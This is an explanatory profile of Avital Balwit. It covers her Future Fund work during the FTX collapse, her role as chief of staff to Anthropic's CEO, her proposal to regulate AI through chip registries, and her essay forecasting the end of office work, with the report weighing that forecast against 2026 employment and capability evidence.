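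They questioned whether the money behind the fund was legitimate and expected the fund would be unable to honour many of its promised grants. They apologised to the people they had funded and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity, since they no longer worked there.

ABI reported that some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, while others tried to return grants before anyone could order them to. The total left unpaid is uncertain. Longterm Wiki puts the unpaid commitments at about $160 million across effective altruism, but that is more than the Future Fund had committed in total by June, and it had already paid some of that. Either the fund committed much more after June, or the figure includes other grants or money already paid.

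MacAskill also published *A personal statement on FTX*, in which he rejected the idea that good ends could justify misusing customers' money. Searches turned up no comparable statement by Balwit, so the joint letter is the best evidence of her response. It is weaker evidence of what any of the five knew beforehand, because it is their own account, though nothing found contradicts it. Searches also turned up no court record or reputable report that accuses Balwit of wrongdoing or suggests that she knew about the misuse of customers' money, and no source saying that she worked at FTX's exchange or at Alameda, where the fraud took place.

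## Her role at Anthropic, from press reports and her own essays

Balwit joined Anthropic within about a year of the Future Fund's closure. The best evidence of the date is her article in the magazine Asterisk, *How We Can Regulate AI*, where she mentions that she works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Avital Balwit*, a blogger's summary of her essays, dates the article to 2023. The article's contents fit that date, since Balwit mentions ChatGPT reaching 100 million users, which happened early that year, and refers to the AI testing group METR as ARC Evals, the name it used until December 2023.

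She therefore joined between 11 November 2022 and the end of 2023, but searches turned up no source for the month or her first role. By 17 May 2024 she was chief of staff to the CEO, according to the author note under *My last three years of work* (Balwit, 2024), her essay in Palladium magazine. That is a year before The Free Press used that job title for her. Anthropic may have hired her as chief of staff, or she may have moved into the role later.

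These dates also make an Oxford degree less likely, because her work at the Future Fund, and possibly her start at Anthropic, would have come during the two-year course. 量子位 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, wrote that she continued her studies at Oxford after winning the Rhodes Scholarship, but it cited no source and did not mention a degree.

### Her proposal for regulating AI

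In the Asterisk article, Balwit argued that governments should regulate advanced AI through the chips used to train it, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and track. Fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced chips, and manufacturers already marked each one with a number that is hard to remove. A registry could record who owned every chip. Anyone with many chips would also have to register each major training run in advance, describing the model and the planned safety tests.

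To catch false registrations, she suggested a method from Yonadav Shavit, a Harvard researcher, in which chips occasionally save snapshots of their work for a regulator to check. The regulator could fine a developer that broke the rules, confiscate its chips or stop the training run. In her 2021 essay she had called a general pause on AI "deeply implausible", but stopping one unsafe run is a much smaller step. The rules would have mainly affected a few large developers, including her employer.

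She also discussed how developers might evade the system by training a model on many weaker machines in different places. By her rough calculation, 10,000 laptops could do the computing used to train GPT-3 in a month, and 600,000 could do it in a night. This was not practical in 2023, because slow connections between distant machines hold up training, and the 10,000 laptops alone would have cost $24 million. She thought that if it became practical, ordinary intelligence work could probably detect an operation that large.

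Deciding what the regulator should require is harder. Balwit wrote that nobody knew how to train a model that would consistently refuse to do harm, and that tests for dangerous abilities were at an early stage. Without good tests, a regulator could use a registry to find out who was training a powerful model, but not whether the model was safe.

### What a chief of staff does there

Searches turned up no official description of Balwit's job. According to Buteau's summary of her essays, writing is a regular part of her work, but for many emails and memos she had become more of an editor-in-chief, giving Claude the relevant documents, asking it for a draft and then revising it. 量子位 describes her as the link between Amodei and the other executives, which fits the usual meaning of her title, but the outlet doesn't give a source.

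In *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*, a Fortune article of 18 June, Fore (2026) wrote that every other senior leader reports to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president. Fore quoted a Bloomberg interview in which Dario Amodei called the arrangement "incredibly freeing".

Bloomberg released *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) on 10 June and a longer interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a week later. 量子位 wrote about the single direct report on 14 June, before the longer interview came out. Fore didn't name the chief of staff, but 量子位 identified her as Balwit.

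Amodei knows who reports to him, so the claim is reliable for June 2026. Fore wrote that Amodei had managed only one person "all this time", but Fore quoted no remarks about when the arrangement began.

The arrangement is unusual, since the average chief executive manages around ten people and Jensen Huang of Nvidia manages about 60. Dario Amodei said it frees him for other things, such as negotiating with the Pentagon, and he told Bloomberg that he spends probably half his time talking to staff about the company's culture. A management professor told Fore that Anthropic's chief executive could manage with one direct report because the company's top team is less complex than Nvidia's. That explains less, because Anthropic's other executives still need a manager, and Amodei's sister, Daniela, does that work.

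Balwit, Amodei's only direct report, coordinates his priorities. She probably sees more of him than most executives do, and she may influence what he reads and whom he meets. But her position doesn't make her second in command or give her authority over the executives, who report to his sister, and Amodei can consult any of them whenever he likes. Searches found no account of a company decision that she made or changed.

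The 量子位 article of 14 June 2026 is the latest source found that names her as chief of staff. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, but the filing may not show whether she still holds the post, because such filings must list directors and executive officers, and a chief of staff is often neither.

### "My Last Five Years of Work"

Balwit's Palladium essay brought her much wider attention than her earlier work. She gave her age as 25 and wrote, "These next three years might be the last few years that I work." The essay, now titled "My Last Five Years of Work", originally had three years in its title, according to Alan Thompson, an AI commentator who keeps an archived copy.

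The change was in place by 17 May 2024, the day the essay came out. *The Obsolescence of Knowledge Work* (2024), a blog post from that day, gives the essay's title with "five" and its opening with "three". Searches turned up no explanation. Later in the essay, Balwit wrote that skilled manual workers could expect to work for "much longer than five more years", so five years may have been her upper estimate for office work, though this is a guess. Three years would end in May 2027 and five in May 2029.

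#### The forecast

Balwit expected AI to keep improving because more computing power, more data and better algorithms had improved it predictably so far. She compared making a new model to baking a cake, since most of a model's ability comes from months of training that developers can't easily adjust afterwards. When progress seems to stall, the next model may still be in training.

She also thought office workers were wrong to judge AI by its failure to write award-winning books, since most of the people whose jobs it might take haven't written any either. An employer only needs it to do a task better than whoever would otherwise do it.

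She concluded that "essentially anything that a remote worker can do, AI will do better". Customer service, copywriting and tax preparation were among the first jobs at risk, and she saw the same change beginning in software development and contract law. Electricians and hairdressers would last much longer, because robots were improving more slowly than language models. Regulation would keep some people in medicine and the civil service. She also expected lasting demand for counsellors, babysitters and priests, because many people want a relationship with a human.

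According to a note under the essay, she wrote it entirely in her personal capacity and it doesn't reflect Anthropic's views. But press coverage emphasized her employer. Fortune covered the essay in *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left* (Royle, 2024), and Business Insider also introduced her as an Anthropic employee. Aalborg University in Denmark later made the essay required reading on a course.

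Royle made Balwit's forecast sound firmer than it was. She wrote that Balwit's job and most others were "destined for obsolescence", but Balwit had written that these "might" be her last years of work and that the technology, "should it arrive", seemed likely to end employment. Royle also counted Balwit among "C-suite executives", which overstates a chief of staff's rank.

Balwit's job let her see each new Claude model up close, but it also gave her an incentive to believe in them, since Anthropic makes money if AI can do people's work.

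#### Whether people can be happy without jobs

Korinek had spoken in 2020 of AI destroying people's livelihoods. Balwit set that danger aside by assuming that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or some other transfer would meet people's financial needs. She admitted that this "may feel like cheating", but it let her concentrate on whether people would be happy.

Unemployed people tend to be less healthy and more anxious, but illness can also cause people to lose their jobs. To separate the two effects, Balwit used a study of the collapse of Spain's construction industry, which put people out of work regardless of their health. Unemployment made them about 15% more likely to report poorer health and about a third more likely to report a mental disorder. Losing a job therefore seems to do harm, but these workers had also lost their wages, and Balwit suspected that much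 of the harm came from the lost income and from shame.

Balwit's best evidence on shame is a study of Canadians temporarily laid off early in the pandemic. In April 2020 they reported less distress than people who were still working, and by May the two groups were about equal. Many described the time as a forced vacation. Lay-offs were so common that few people blamed themselves, and government support helped with the bills. But these workers had the prospect of returning to work, which people replaced by AI wouldn't have. Distress also rose later in the pandemic, perhaps because savings ran out, as Balwit suggested, or because long unemployment feels different from a short break.

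The other studies she cited are more mixed:

- **Plant closures:** among older American workers, men were more depressed after being laid off than after a whole plant closed, as her theory about shame predicts. Women showed the opposite pattern, and Balwit acknowledged that the researchers had no good explanation.
- **Free time:** a study of leisure found that people can have too much of it, but not if they spend it socially or productively.
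- **Retirement:** an American study found that retirement worsened mental health by 6–9%, while a French study of about 15,000 people found less fatigue and fewer symptoms of depression.

Her historical comparisons are weaker. American women reported declining happiness between the 1970s and the 2000s, as more of them took paid work, but much else changed in those decades. Balwit conceded that the trend doesn't show they would be happier without jobs. She also pointed to the landed gentry, who did little work and "seem to have been fine", though she noted that nobody surveyed them. The gentry also had servants and a rank above almost everyone else, and a whole society can't share that advantage.

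#### The problem of a partial transition

Balwit's argument about shame works best if almost everyone stops working at about the same time, but she predicted that people would lose their work at different times. If AI replaces accountants years before robots replace plumbers, the accountants will be unemployed among neighbours who still go to work.

Basic income is harder to arrange in those years as well. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Molly Kinder, a researcher who was leaving the Brookings Institution, asked why anyone would keep policing the streets, building houses or staffing hospitals if everyone were given enough to replace a software engineer's salary. "You've just destroyed the labor market," she said. Kinder wasn't replying to Balwit, but her objection applies to the essay, because a society that has automated only its office work still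 needs nurses and builders.

The payments could be smaller, which would leave nurses and builders with a good reason to work. Former software engineers would be much poorer, but not necessarily destitute. The Canadian study also suggests that unemployment doesn't have to be universal to lose much of its shame, since many of the country's workers kept their jobs. Balwit had said she was leaving the money question to others. By Buteau's account, Balwit took it up in a later essay, where she supported transfers that preserve people's dignity and security but didn't treat basic income as the only option.

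### How the forecast looks in late 2026

In May 2024 Balwit accepted that AI systems were not yet "coding long sequences" on their own. They have since improved very quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports this progress in "time horizons", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on newer and harder tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

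This strongly supports her view that models would keep improving. It supports her forecast about jobs less strongly, because METR's tasks are mostly software and a model that fails half the time can replace a worker only if its output is easy to check.

The effect on employment so far is much smaller. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics, November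 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes.

One possible reason for the gap is that AI helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. The MIT economist David Autor argued for this possibility three months before Balwit's essay, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). He suggested that AI could extend expertise to more workers and denied that it had to destroy jobs.

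Amodei thinks this stage may be temporary. He told Bloomberg that when AI does 90% of a job, a person can become ten times as productive at the remaining 10%, until AI can do nearly all of that too. He said AI already wrote all or almost all of the code at Anthropic and still made the company's engineers more productive, but for some people it was starting to make more sense to let the AI work alone. If he is right, employment could stay steady until AI can do nearly all of the work and then fall, so current employment figures can't rule out Balwit's forecast.

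Amodei's warning is narrower than Balwit's. In 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Asked about the figure in June 2026, he said he didn't know exactly what would happen but was still about as concerned. Their agreement adds little support to either forecast, since they work closely together and draw on much of the same evidence.

In a 2025 essay, according to Buteau, Balwit still expected transformative AI within a few years but was less certain how quickly it would spread through the economy. This view fits the evidence since then better than the Palladium essay does. The original three years end in May 2027, so remote work would have to collapse within about five months for the shorter forecast to come true for office workers in general.

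Her job is a poor test of her forecast. It includes the reading, summarising and drafting that she expected AI to take over first, and Claude already does some of that work. But it also depends on Amodei's trust in her personally, and she expected work based on human relationships to last longest.
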